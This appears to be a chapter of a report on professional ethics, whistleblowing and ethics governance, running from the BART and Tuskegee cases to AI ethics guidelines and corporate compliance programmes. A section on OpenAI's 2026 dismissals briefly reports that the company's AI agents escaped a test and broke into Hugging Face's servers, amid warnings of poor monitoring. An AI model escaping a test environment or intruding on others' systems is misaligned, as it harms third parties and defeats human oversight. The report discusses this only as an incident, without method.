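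The railway opened that September. Three weeks later, a faulty part in the control system caused a train to speed up when it should have slowed down, and it ran off the end of the track at Fremont station, injuring several people. The accident supported the engineers' view that the system needed more testing, though it did not prove all their criticisms.

The engineers sued, and in 1975 the IEEE argued in a brief to the court that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise that the employer will not dismiss the engineer for protecting public safety as the profession's ethics require. If the court had accepted this, codes would have become much more powerful, because even employers who had never agreed to one would have had to respect it. The court never ruled on the argument. The engineers settled for a reported $75,000, partly because their false denials would have hurt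 them at trial. In 1978 the IEEE gave them an award for public service.

Courts later accepted only part of the IEEE's idea. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, but many states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court ruled that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, though not if it serves only the profession's own interests. California's courts look for public policy in the constitution, statutes or regulations, so an engineer there cannot rely on a code alone.

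The IEEE also tried to help its members directly. In the late 1970s it investigated the case of Virginia Edgerton, a computer specialist in New York. She had warned that a new system for prosecutors would slow the police dispatch system on the same computer, and she lost her job after sending her warning to senior officials. The IEEE concluded that she had acted properly, but it could not make the city take her back. In 1996 its ethics committee opened a hotline for engineers with ethical problems at work, but the IEEE's leadership suspended the hotline within about a year.

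David Parnas was in a much safer position. In 1985 this prominent software engineer joined a panel that advised the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The panel paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had worked for the US Navy for years and had no general objection to military research. He resigned within weeks because he believed that nobody could ever trust the software. His reasons were roughly these:

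- The programmers could not know in advance what weapons and decoys an enemy would use, so they could not specify exactly what the software had to do.
- They could not test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
- Large programs become reliable only after people have used them and corrected the errors, but this war would end before anyone could correct anything.

A country that could not trust its shield would keep its own missiles, and its opponent would build more to be sure of getting through. The plan would therefore fail in Reagan's stated aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete. Other members of the panel saw the programme as a chance to fund good research. Parnas thought it was dishonest to take money for a goal that they did not expect to reach. The rest of the panel reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible with a less centralised design, and the programme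 continued until 1993.

Parnas published his reasons and started a national debate about the software. He could do this because he had a university post and his argument relied on general knowledge of software rather than secret information. The three engineers at BART had neither advantage. Resignations can still have political effects. Citing people with knowledge of the negotiations, LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a researcher's departure from the AI company Anthropic was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

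Dissenters could also find support in an organisation independent of their employers. Computer scientists at Stanford University and the research centre Xerox PARC began to organise in 1981 and founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in 1983. It first opposed the use of computers in nuclear war, such as plans to launch missiles on the basis of a computer warning, and then joined the campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its Boston chapter helped to organise a public debate on whether the initiative's software could be reliable. The organisation later worked on privacy and on computers in the workplace, and ran conferences on participatory design, which grew out of the Norwegian union projects. Its Norbert Wiener Award went to Parnas in 1987, Joseph Weizenbaum in 1988 and Kristen Nygaard in 1990.

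The organisation had members in more than 30 countries at its height. It dissolved in 2013, just before the revival of AI ethics. Some of its work continued elsewhere, notably at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which began as one of its projects. The organisation showed that computing professionals could influence a public debate without a licensing board or an enforceable code. But it relied on volunteers and could not protect anybody's job, and after it dissolved, newcomers to AI ethics no longer had the most obvious organisation to join.

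### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A few months earlier, the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for that investigation.

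The two sides disagree about why the researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also fear that the dismissals will discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

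Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. The letter also refers to press reports that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

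In both the BART and OpenAI cases, staff had reportedly warned managers about poor testing or monitoring before an accident, and the employer dismissed people over how they had communicated, without conceding that safety was the issue. But the BART engineers' warnings became public, so outsiders could judge them. It is still unclear what the three OpenAI researchers shared. Nolan cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good reasons to protect, and notes that it may have had nothing to do with the safety incidents. On this evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's dismissals were justified.

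The ACM code would not settle the dispute even if it bound everyone involved. It allows professionals to disclose confidential information that is evidence that someone has violated the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to "appropriate authorities". The code does not define these, so it is unclear whether a private safety organisation counts.

### What whistleblower law covers

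The law is clearer on this point and less favourable to the researchers. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explains that California protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. It does not protect disclosures to the press or to private groups, and Bullock thinks it probably should not. His view is understandable, because a company could hardly keep secrets if each employee could choose an outside group to share them with. But no government agency had investigated the Hugging Face break-in as closely as METR, so the law may not protect reports to the people best able to understand them.

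California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has given staff at AI companies some further protection since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably includes researchers like these three. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic" risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises this threshold. The law also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously within the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects and weakened its safeguards.

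Most other states protect only reports that an employer has broken the law, but many of the harms feared in this field are not yet illegal. Contracts can also keep people quiet. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have done little to protect him.

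Several federal proposals would go further. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. These rules would have helped an employee who warned a government agency that OpenAI's agents might escape from a test. But Grassley's bill, as introduced, covers only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people within the company, so an employee who gave the same warning to METR or Redwood Research without permission could still lose their job.

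## What happened when medical ethics was copied for new technologies?

In the 1970s the United States gave committees the legal power to stop medical research that mistreated its subjects. The institutions that later copied medical ethics for genetics, biotechnology and AI mostly adopted its principles and expert panels but not this power.

### Tuskegee and the law of 1974

The American reforms began when a former government employee went to the press. In 1932 the US Public Health Service had started a study of untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* counts 399 men with the disease and 201 without it. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and offered them meals, medical exams and burial insurance. The University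 of South Florida's *Tuskegee timeline* says the study was supposed to last six months. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that by 1972, 28 of the men had died of syphilis and 100 of its complications, and that 40 wives and 19 newborns had caught it.

Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients for the Public Health Service, began to complain to his superiors in 1966. In 1969, a panel of doctors reviewed the study and recommended that it continue. Buxtun had left the service by 1972, when he told the Associated Press, and the *New York Times* ran the agency's story on its front page. Casiraghi's history of official ethics bodies, *Anything new under the sun?* (2023), notes that the medical community ignored the story or accused the press of interfering with research. A government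 panel then found the study "ethically unjustified", and officials ended it in November 1972. In 1974, the government settled a lawsuit by the men and their families for $10 million.

In the same year, Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974). Congress had held hearings on a national commission as early as 1968, and scientists had feared that politicians would start to decide which experiments they could do. The act instead created a temporary commission to identify ethical principles for research on people and to recommend rules. Exactly five of its eleven members had to have experience of such research, so outsiders from fields such as law, theology and philosophy held the majority. The secretary of health, education and welfare had to publish most of the commission's recommendations for public comment. If he decided not to act on one, he had to publish his reasons.

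The act also required institutions that applied for federal health-research money to have an institutional review board. Since 1966, the Public Health Service had required similar committees at the universities it funded, but this had not helped the men in its own study.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a review board needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Researchers may not start a study that requires review until the board approves it. The board can demand changes or refuse. If it refuses, a university's officials cannot approve the study themselves, as Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research* explains. A board can also halt a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, still included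 this power in June 2026, under *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*.

### Three principles, then four

The commission worked on its principles for nearly four years, including four days at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont conference centre. In 1979 the government published them as *The Belmont Report*. Earlier codes, such as the Nuremberg Code that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, consisted of rules. The commission thought that such rules were often hard to interpret, sometimes conflicted and did not cover complex situations. It wanted broader principles that people could use to write and criticise rules, and it chose three:

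- **Respect for persons** means letting people make their own decisions if they can, and protecting them if they cannot. Researchers must therefore get informed consent, which requires that subjects receive enough information, understand it and agree freely.
- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm and doing as much good as possible. Researchers must weigh a study's risks against its benefits.
- **Justice** means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers must not choose subjects because they are easy to find or manipulate. The commission's examples included Tuskegee, where researchers used poor Black men to study a disease that affects everyone.

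The commission warned that these principles would not settle every dispute. For example, respect for persons seems to require both giving prisoners the chance to volunteer for research and protecting them from pressure to do so.

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp worked on the commission's staff while writing a textbook with James Childress. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) uses four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. It separates the duty to avoid harm (non-maleficence) from the duty to do good (beneficence), and covers medical care as well as research. This approach became known as principlism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* places it between grand moral theories, such as utilitarianism, and methods that start from individual cases.

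None of the four principles automatically outranks the others, so people have to make them more specific and then balance them. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Beneficence favours the transfusion, while autonomy favours letting her refuse. Her doctors might specify that autonomy protects only informed and voluntary refusals, and then check whether she understands that she will probably die. If she understands this, hospitals today normally respect her decision. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant could both accept this procedure for different reasons.

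The principles were less of a break with the past than they may seem. Casiraghi quotes Ruth Faden and Beauchamp's history of informed consent, which describes the principles as "post hoc philosophical backfilling" for practices that scientists had supposedly endorsed for years. By then, however, scientists no longer judged for themselves whether they were following those practices.

### Why officials wanted a short list

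The sociologist John Evans has tried to explain why such a short list became so successful. As Evans (2022) recounts in *A Critical History of Bioethics*, scientists and theologians debating genetic engineering or organ transplants in the 1960s asked whether humanity should aim to perfect itself, obey God or eliminate inequality. Congress could have chosen among these goals and banned technologies that did not serve them. Instead, it asked a commission for principles that civil servants could apply.

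According to Evans, a short list suited unelected officials, who could not appear to impose their own values. The commission presented its principles as values that Americans already shared. Americans also expect officials to follow rules rather than use their own judgement, and the principles resembled rules. With only a few principles to weigh, a decision looked like a calculation that the public could follow. Evans (2000), in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, had already linked the method's appeal to the Western idea that people far from a public decision should be able to check it. Casiraghi reports that one member of the commission thought an early draft with seven principles was not "crisp enough". The list was also acceptable to doctors and scientists, who already agreed with most of it and mainly disputed who would apply it.

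Evans objects that the principles ended official debate about which goals to pursue. After that, people could argue only about whether a particular technique served the goals already on the list. Theologians left because they wanted to discuss the goals themselves. Evans gives the example of a trial of cochlear implants, devices that help some deaf people hear. A critic might fear that the trial will teach society to devalue bodily diversity, but to raise this with a review board, the critic would have to describe it as harm to an individual subject, which is unlikely to work.

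The federal rules support Evans, because under them boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board could therefore stop a gene-editing trial that endangered its subjects, but it could not stop a safe one on the grounds that the results might help parents design their children.

This limit is reasonable because, without it, a handful of people at a university could block research whose political uses they disliked. Evans's history shows only that principlism was convenient for officials, which doesn't make it wrong. Evans also acknowledges that, outside official bodies, philosophers who write for the public still debate ends. Congress considered the wider questions too, since the 1974 act told the commission to study the "ethical, social, and legal implications" of medical advances for society. But that study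 had far less influence than the three principles.

Evans has proposed that bioethicists work with social scientists to find out which values citizens use when they think about new technologies. According to a review in Commonweal, bioethicists would then weigh those values as they now weigh the standard principles. This could bring back some of the ends that are no longer on the official list. However, a survey cannot determine which values should take priority when citizens disagree.

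### An office for the wider questions

In 1972, Congress had created a separate institution, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study how technology affects society. It gave members technical advice that did not come from the president's agencies, which had far more experts. Some politicians suspected that technology assessment was regulation in disguise, so the office's supporters stressed that it would only inform Congress. A board of twelve members of Congress governed the office and decided what it would study.

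At first, the office tried to warn Congress early about the side effects of new technologies. It soon found that nobody could foresee these effects completely or describe them without making value judgements, so it began to set out several possible policies for Congress to choose from. It published hundreds of reports and became known as reliable and unbiased. In 1988 it supported one of David Parnas's main objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative, finding a significant probability that the missile shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed.

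The office closed in 1995, after Republicans won control of both houses of Congress and promised to cut spending. Critics thought the office was too close to the Democrats. According to Casiraghi, the new majority would have shut it down if it had claimed more independence, but it looked superfluous as long as it only answered requests for advice. Congress said it wanted to save money and avoid duplication, and transferred the office's functions to the Library of Congress. The savings were small, since the office cost only about $22 million a year.

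Review boards survived the same Congress. They had a narrower remit than the office, and universities could not get federal research money without them. The office could examine almost any effect of a technology on society, but it depended on a single client, Congress, which was free to ignore it.

Several European countries had copied the office by then, starting with France in 1983. Some went further than the original. For example, some agencies invited ordinary citizens to take part in assessments, and the Dutch tried to influence technologies while engineers were still designing them. The European Parliament set up its own assessment body in 1987. But Casiraghi finds that technology assessment at the EU level continued to have small budgets and little influence on policy. EU officials increasingly turned to ethics instead.

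### From genes to AI

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the whole of human DNA, it included a programme to study its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), almost the same phrase that Congress had used in 1974. The programme gave scholars from different fields a share of the project's budget to study problems before the technology spread, and some social scientists worked alongside researchers in the laboratory. The programme could not stop any research, and its scholars depended on the project for money, but it could persuade people with power. In 1995 one of its working groups helped draft recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance, and in 2008 Congress passed a law against such discrimination.

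The EU had different reasons for copying American bioethics. In the early 1990s the European Commission wanted to develop a biotechnology industry, but many citizens and some governments objected to genetic engineering. Member states usually regulated life sciences research themselves, and they disagreed about its morality. In 1991 the Commission appointed a group of six advisers on the ethics of biotechnology, including scientists, lawyers, philosophers and theologians. Casiraghi argues that the group let the EU deal with moral questions without forcing member states to agree on them.

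In 1992 a Green member of the European Parliament reported that many public-interest groups considered the advisers a "tranquilizer pill for public opinion". The Parliament complained in 1997 that the group paid too much attention to the interests of research and too little to the effects on society, and that nobody had consulted the Parliament about the appointments. That year the Commission replaced the group with the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which covers all fields of science and technology. EU lawmakers had to consider its opinions whenever a new directive touched on values, but did not have to follow them.

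The EU also copied the genome project's research programme, changing "implications" to "aspects" in the name, and funded such work from 1994. By about 2011, Commission officials thought this research came too late in a technology's development. They replaced it with "responsible research and innovation", which was supposed to involve citizens and companies from the start and to treat ethics as a help to innovation instead of a restriction. Casiraghi finds that the new approach had many of the old problems. Nobody agreed on exactly what it meant, and bringing citizens together with researchers and companies was harder than its promoters had suggested.

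In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The final version, published in April 2019, has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three closely match principles from medical ethics. Explicability means people should be able to find out how an AI system works and why it produced a result. Ratti argues that explicability can also be reduced to older principles, such as justice and respect for autonomy.

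The group also adopted the preference for means over ends. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of its members, was responsible for drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. His list included lethal autonomous weapons and government systems that score citizens on their behaviour. Metzinger later wrote that many industry representatives insisted on removing the term "red lines". The final guidelines mention such uses only as "critical concerns". According to Véliz, critics blamed the result on the group having too few professional ethicists and too many people from industry.

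The public had little say over the principles once the group had adopted them. The group had invited comments on its whole draft in December 2018. After publishing the final version, it ran a pilot in which organisations could test the guidelines but suggest changes only to the checklist at the end. Most participants were technology companies, and the European Commission was free to ignore their feedback. The American law of 1974 was stricter, because it required the secretary to give public reasons for rejecting the American commission's advice.

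Casiraghi infers from this history that the EU has used ethics partly to make its policies look legitimate. The 2019 guidelines support this reading, since they warn that a lack of trust could slow the uptake of AI and so prevent its economic benefits. Casiraghi's later thesis, *The “Ethification” of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that AI ethics in the EU often becomes a technocratic exercise without the usual checks of technology regulation. It proposes either giving ethics a smaller role or treating its questions openly as political ones. But experts whom a government appoints to calm the public may still give sound advice, and the more important question is what happens when the government dislikes it.

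In this case, the EU's legislators eventually went further than the experts had. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the guidelines as non-binding and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. But the act also sets binding requirements on several of the same subjects, such as human oversight and technical robustness, for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk.

The act also made one of Metzinger's red lines law. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in an unrelated context. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes AI used only for military purposes. Still, the ban on social scoring supports Casiraghi's view that decisions about ends belong in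 politics, because elected politicians were able to ban something that a committee seeking consensus could not even call a red line.

### Is AI development too different from medicine?

By 2019, at least 84 organisations and partnerships had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the four principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned that the AI principles might achieve much less than the medical ones had. Mittelstadt argued that the medical principles influenced practice because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

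| Condition | In medicine | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and duties to clients | Doctors and patients both want the patient's health, and doctors must put the patient first | Companies, users and the people affected may want different things, and companies owe their main duty to shareholders |
| Professional history | Doctors have developed norms of good practice over centuries | Developers come from many fields and have no shared account of good conduct |
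| Tested methods | Committees, hospital policies and past cases turn principles into practice | Most methods have been tried mainly in universities |
| Legal accountability | Patients can sue, and boards can take away a doctor's licence | Developers need no licence, and few laws apply specifically to their work |

Doctors and patients share common aims in ordinary medical care, but researchers and their subjects do so much less. The Belmont commission defined practice as treatment meant only to benefit a patient, and research as work meant to produce general knowledge. A researcher can therefore gain from a study that harms its subjects, as happened at Tuskegee. Review boards exist because researchers and subjects can't be relied on to want the same thing. A company that tests a new product on its users is in a similar position, so the lack of common aims is a reason to copy review boards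 rather than to expect them to fail.

Medicine's professional history also protected patients less than one might expect. Véliz quotes the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, under which patients' obedience to a doctor's orders was supposed to be "prompt and implicit". The Tuskegee study began long after doctors first swore the Hippocratic Oath and continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code. Mittelstadt accepts that such standards did not always prevent abuse, but argues that they at least gave people something to judge it by.

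Mittelstadt has a better argument about difficulties in the work itself, which more professional experience would not remove. Doctors can often see what happens to their patients, while developers may never learn whom their system has harmed. Because large teams build these systems, it can also be hard to trace a mistake to one person or decision.

The lack of tested methods is a problem, but it may be temporary. Agreement on a principle does not justify any particular rule derived from it. For example, nearly everyone who writes AI principles supports fairness, but psychometricians had shown by 1976 that several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Mittelstadt notes that even in hospitals, people seldom appeal directly to the four principles when making decisions. They rely on policies and precedents that apply the principles to familiar situations. Medicine developed much of this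 guidance after the principles appeared, and Casiraghi considers it possible that AI will do the same with time.

The fourth condition is the most important because the others partly depend on it. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals and drug companies also have financial interests, but replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to those interests. If so, the law protects patients more than any shared aim does. Mittelstadt also cites a review of many studies which found that codes made no measurable difference to unethical conduct unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The AI Act has since narrowed the gap in Europe, though it regulates particular systems and uses and does not create a profession with duties to its clients.

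Véliz, writing in the same year, was more hopeful about learning from medicine. She proposed that every technology company have an ethics committee to educate staff, write policy and advise on difficult cases. The committee could block grossly unethical projects, and its members would keep their jobs whatever they recommended. In less clear cases, a manager could overrule the committee but would face more serious consequences if things went wrong, as doctors do when they ignore a hospital committee. Véliz also supported a legal duty of loyalty from technology companies to their users.

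Véliz's argument is mostly compatible with Mittelstadt's, because she wants to create several of the things he says are missing. They differ more over how much codes can do without the law. Véliz points out, correctly, that the *Belmont Report* shaped research around the world although it was not legally binding. But in the United States the government backed it with binding rules, and a university that broke them could lose its funding. The report's history is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary code for AI would work. In some companies, an ethics committee would also have to challenge the product that funds its members' salaries.

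Ratti, who bases the principles on common morality and not on a likeness between AI and medicine, answers a different part of the criticism, that the principles are too vague to follow. In Ratti's view, these critics mistake the principles for rules, when people are meant to weigh them against one another. A list of principles is more like a constitution, which gives general guidance and leaves each community to work out detailed standards. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a principle to tell an engineer what to do, but it does not answer Mittelstadt's complaint about accountability, because a constitution also needs courts and officials to enforce it.

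One part of medicine's history counts against Mittelstadt's pessimism. American medicine already had malpractice law and licences in 1970, but they had not protected the men at Tuskegee. Judges, journalists and politicians had to force the main changes in research ethics on doctors and scientists. If a profession needed a strong ethical culture before anyone could regulate it, these changes could hardly have happened. Bioethics later became less of an outsider, and Evans quotes the historian Charles Rosenberg, who wrote that it had "taken up residence in the belly of the medical whale".

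The American government had leverage over medical researchers that it largely lacks over AI companies. Mittelstadt's four conditions do not include this leverage. The government paid for much of the research, so it could require a review board as a condition of its grants. It could extend the requirement to privately funded drug trials because companies need its approval to sell new drugs. Private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI, and in the United States they generally do not need government approval to release a model. The existing rules also exempt many studies that use only publicly available information about people, so even a federally funded university may not need a board's approval to study what people have posted online.

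## How well have company ethics programmes worked?

American companies began to appoint ethics officers in the mid-1980s, so AI companies can draw on about forty years of experience. Employees tend to report less misconduct where they believe managers take ethics seriously. But many companies adopted codes and ethics offices mainly to satisfy outsiders, and these often had little influence on everyday decisions. The best-known ethics teams at AI companies had the same problem, because they could advise on a product but not stop it, and managers could break them up.

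### Defence contractors write codes

In May 1985, federal investigators had 131 cases open against 45 of the Defense Department's 100 largest contractors. The suspected offences included false claims, charging the government for the wrong labour costs and taking kickbacks from subcontractors. That year the navy suspended some of its business with General Dynamics and demanded that it adopt a strict code of ethics. The company then opened the first business ethics office, according to the *Timeline of Business Ethics and Compliance* published by ECI, an association for people who work in the field.

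President Reagan appointed the industrialist David Packard to lead the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management. The commission concluded in *Conduct and Accountability* (1986) that no number of auditors could police some 60,000 prime contractors. Prosecution could not make up for this, since prosecutors declined about six in ten of the suspected frauds that agencies referred to them. The commission therefore wanted contractors to police themselves, overseen by a committee of outside directors.

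Eighteen leading contractors responded by founding the Defense Industry Initiative in 1986, according to its *About DII*. At least 32 had signed its pledge by June. They promised to write codes, train employees in them, protect people who reported violations, and disclose violations to the government. In a poll for the commission, nine in ten Americans thought that strict codes could reduce fraud and waste, but respondents were almost evenly divided on whether contractors would follow codes they wrote themselves.

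The commission's own survey gave some reason for doubt. Most large contractors already had codes, but only about a third of these covered the areas where misconduct was most common, such as billing and quality control. Half the companies with codes gave a copy to every employee. Barely one code in five had procedures to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The commission wrote that companies too often treated publishing a code as "the end product".

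In 1988 the FBI revealed Ill Wind, a large investigation into bribery in defence contracting. Prosecutors eventually charged more than 60 contractors, consultants and officials. Some of the bribery happened before the pledge, so the case does not prove that the pledge failed. But the initiative did nothing to reduce the commercial pressure to win contracts.

### How an ethics programme reduces a fine

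The federal government soon gave every industry a reason to copy the contractors. American companies are generally liable for crimes their employees commit on the job, even if the directors did not know about them. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, introduced lower fines for companies that had made a serious effort to prevent such crimes.

The current rules are in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). To qualify, a company must set standards, train its staff, monitor compliance and let people report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation. It must reward compliance, punish offenders and fix the programme when something goes wrong. A senior manager must have overall responsibility, and whoever runs the programme day to day needs adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board.

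A judge calculates the fine in three steps:

1. The base fine is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain from the crime, the loss it caused at least recklessly, or a figure from a table of offences.
2. The company starts with a culpability score of 5. The judge adds points for aggravating factors, such as senior managers' involvement, and subtracts points for mitigating ones. An effective programme takes off 3.
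3. The score determines two multipliers, which turn the base fine into a range.

With a base fine of $10 million, the results are as follows.

| Company's situation | Score | Multipliers | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective programme and no other factors | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Effective programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| No effective programme, but the company promptly reports itself, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
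| No effective programme, at least 5,000 employees, and a senior executive took part | 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $20–40 million |

The programme cuts the fine by 60%, but self-reporting cuts it by at least 90%. Self-reporting already brings a company's score down to 0, where the multipliers stop falling, so the programme can then only lower the fine within the range for that score. The programme may still be how the company learns of the crime.

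A company normally loses the reduction for its programme if a senior executive took part in the crime. It can keep the reduction if the programme detected the crime first, the company reported it promptly, and the people who run the programme report directly to the board and were not involved. The Sentencing Commission added this exception in 2010, which gave companies a financial reason to let ethics officers bypass the chief executive.

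Very few companies have received the reduction. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), who work for the Sentencing Commission, report in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in the first thirty years and gave the reduction to 11. None of the 11 had reported its own crime. In seven of these cases, the court also raised the score because people with authority had been involved in the crime or had tolerated it.

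Sentenced companies are not typical, so this does not show that almost every programme is useless. If a programme prevents a crime, the company never appears in the figures. Since 1999, prosecutors have also considered a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it, so companies with good programmes may avoid a conviction even after a crime. The rules on fines also apply to only about half of the sentenced organisations, because they exclude most environmental crimes, among others.

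Grilli and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They think the lack of an ethics programme may have contributed to the prosecutions, because almost 90% of the sentenced organisations had none. But about 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have formal programmes whether or not they break the law. In 2021, for the first time, more than half of the sentenced organisations had a programme, so by then having one did little to distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones.

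The guidelines did spread ethics programmes. Other federal agencies adopted the same criteria, and commentators credited the guidelines with helping to create the job of ethics and compliance officer. But the rules require less than the job title suggests. Although the guidelines have listed a culture of "ethical conduct" as a goal since 2004, they define a compliance and ethics programme as one "designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct". A company gets no reduction in its sentence for refusing to do something harmful but legal.

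### Enron had a code too

The energy company Enron had a code of ethics of more than 60 pages when it collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In a statement of principles, Enron told employees to report "without retribution" anything that fell short of its standards. When Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the chairman about the accounts in August 2001, one of the company's outside lawyers wrote a memo on the legal risks of dismissing her.

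The board had already shown how little the code bound senior executives when it allowed the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to run partnerships that did business with Enron and profited at its expense. A 2002 U.S. Senate report on the board's role said the board gave one such approval "With Few Questions Asked".

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Under the SEC's rules, a listed company must disclose whether it has an ethics code for its senior financial officers, explain why if it does not, and disclose any waiver. People often remember the Act as making codes compulsory, but it was the stock exchanges that later required listed companies to have them. Compliance Week's *Ethics waivers rare most posted on corporate web sites* later found that companies seldom reported waivers. Executives may have been following the codes, or boards may have found other ways to allow what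 they wanted.

### What employees say works

Sentencing records cover only companies that got caught. To learn about programmes elsewhere, the management scholars Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 randomly selected employees at six large American companies for *Managing ethics and legal compliance* (1999). They asked about the companies' ethics programmes and the behaviour employees saw around them.

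Programmes worked best where employees thought they were about shared values. They also worked better where leaders were committed to ethics and the company treated employees fairly, rewarded ethical conduct and followed its own policies. Treviño and colleagues report that employees in such companies saw less unethical or illegal behaviour, asked for advice more often and were more willing to give managers bad news. The most harmful factors were a culture of unquestioning obedience or self-interest, and employees' belief that the programme existed only to protect top management from blame.

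In *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs*, Weaver and Treviño (1999) studied one large financial company. They measured how far employees saw its ethics programme as affirming values and how far they saw it as enforcing rules. Seeing it as affirming values was associated with seven good outcomes, and seeing it as enforcing rules with four of those seven. Rules and punishment therefore seem to help, but less than employees' belief that the company is sincere about its values.

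These studies asked the same people about both the programme and its results, which is a serious weakness. Employees who like their employer may praise its ethics programme and overlook misconduct. A well-managed company may also have a good programme and honest staff without one causing the other. The same doubt applies to ECI's *State of Ethics in Large Companies*, which found half as many rule violations at very large companies with effective programmes as at those without them.

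Still, the guidelines reward a company for having a programme that will protect it in court, and the findings show that programmes do worst when employees think that protection is their purpose. Treviño told Workforce that employees who come to this view become very cynical. The legal incentive that spread ethics programmes may therefore have made some of them less effective.

### Decoupling and cosmetic compliance

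Decoupling means having a formal ethics programme that leaves an organisation's everyday decisions unchanged. In the mid-1990s Weaver, Treviño and Philip Cochran surveyed the thousand largest American companies, and 254 replied. Nearly all of these had a written ethics policy, but they differed widely in how they carried it out. The researchers concluded that the vast majority had committed to the low-cost and possibly symbolic part of ethics management.

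*Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999) found that outside pressure was associated mainly with features of ethics programmes that are easy to decouple from a company's work. Senior managers' own commitment was associated with these features too, but also with ones that are harder to ignore, such as considering ethics when judging an employee's performance. Only about a quarter of the companies surveyed replied, and those with something to be proud of were probably more likely to do so, so decoupling may have been more widespread than the survey suggests.

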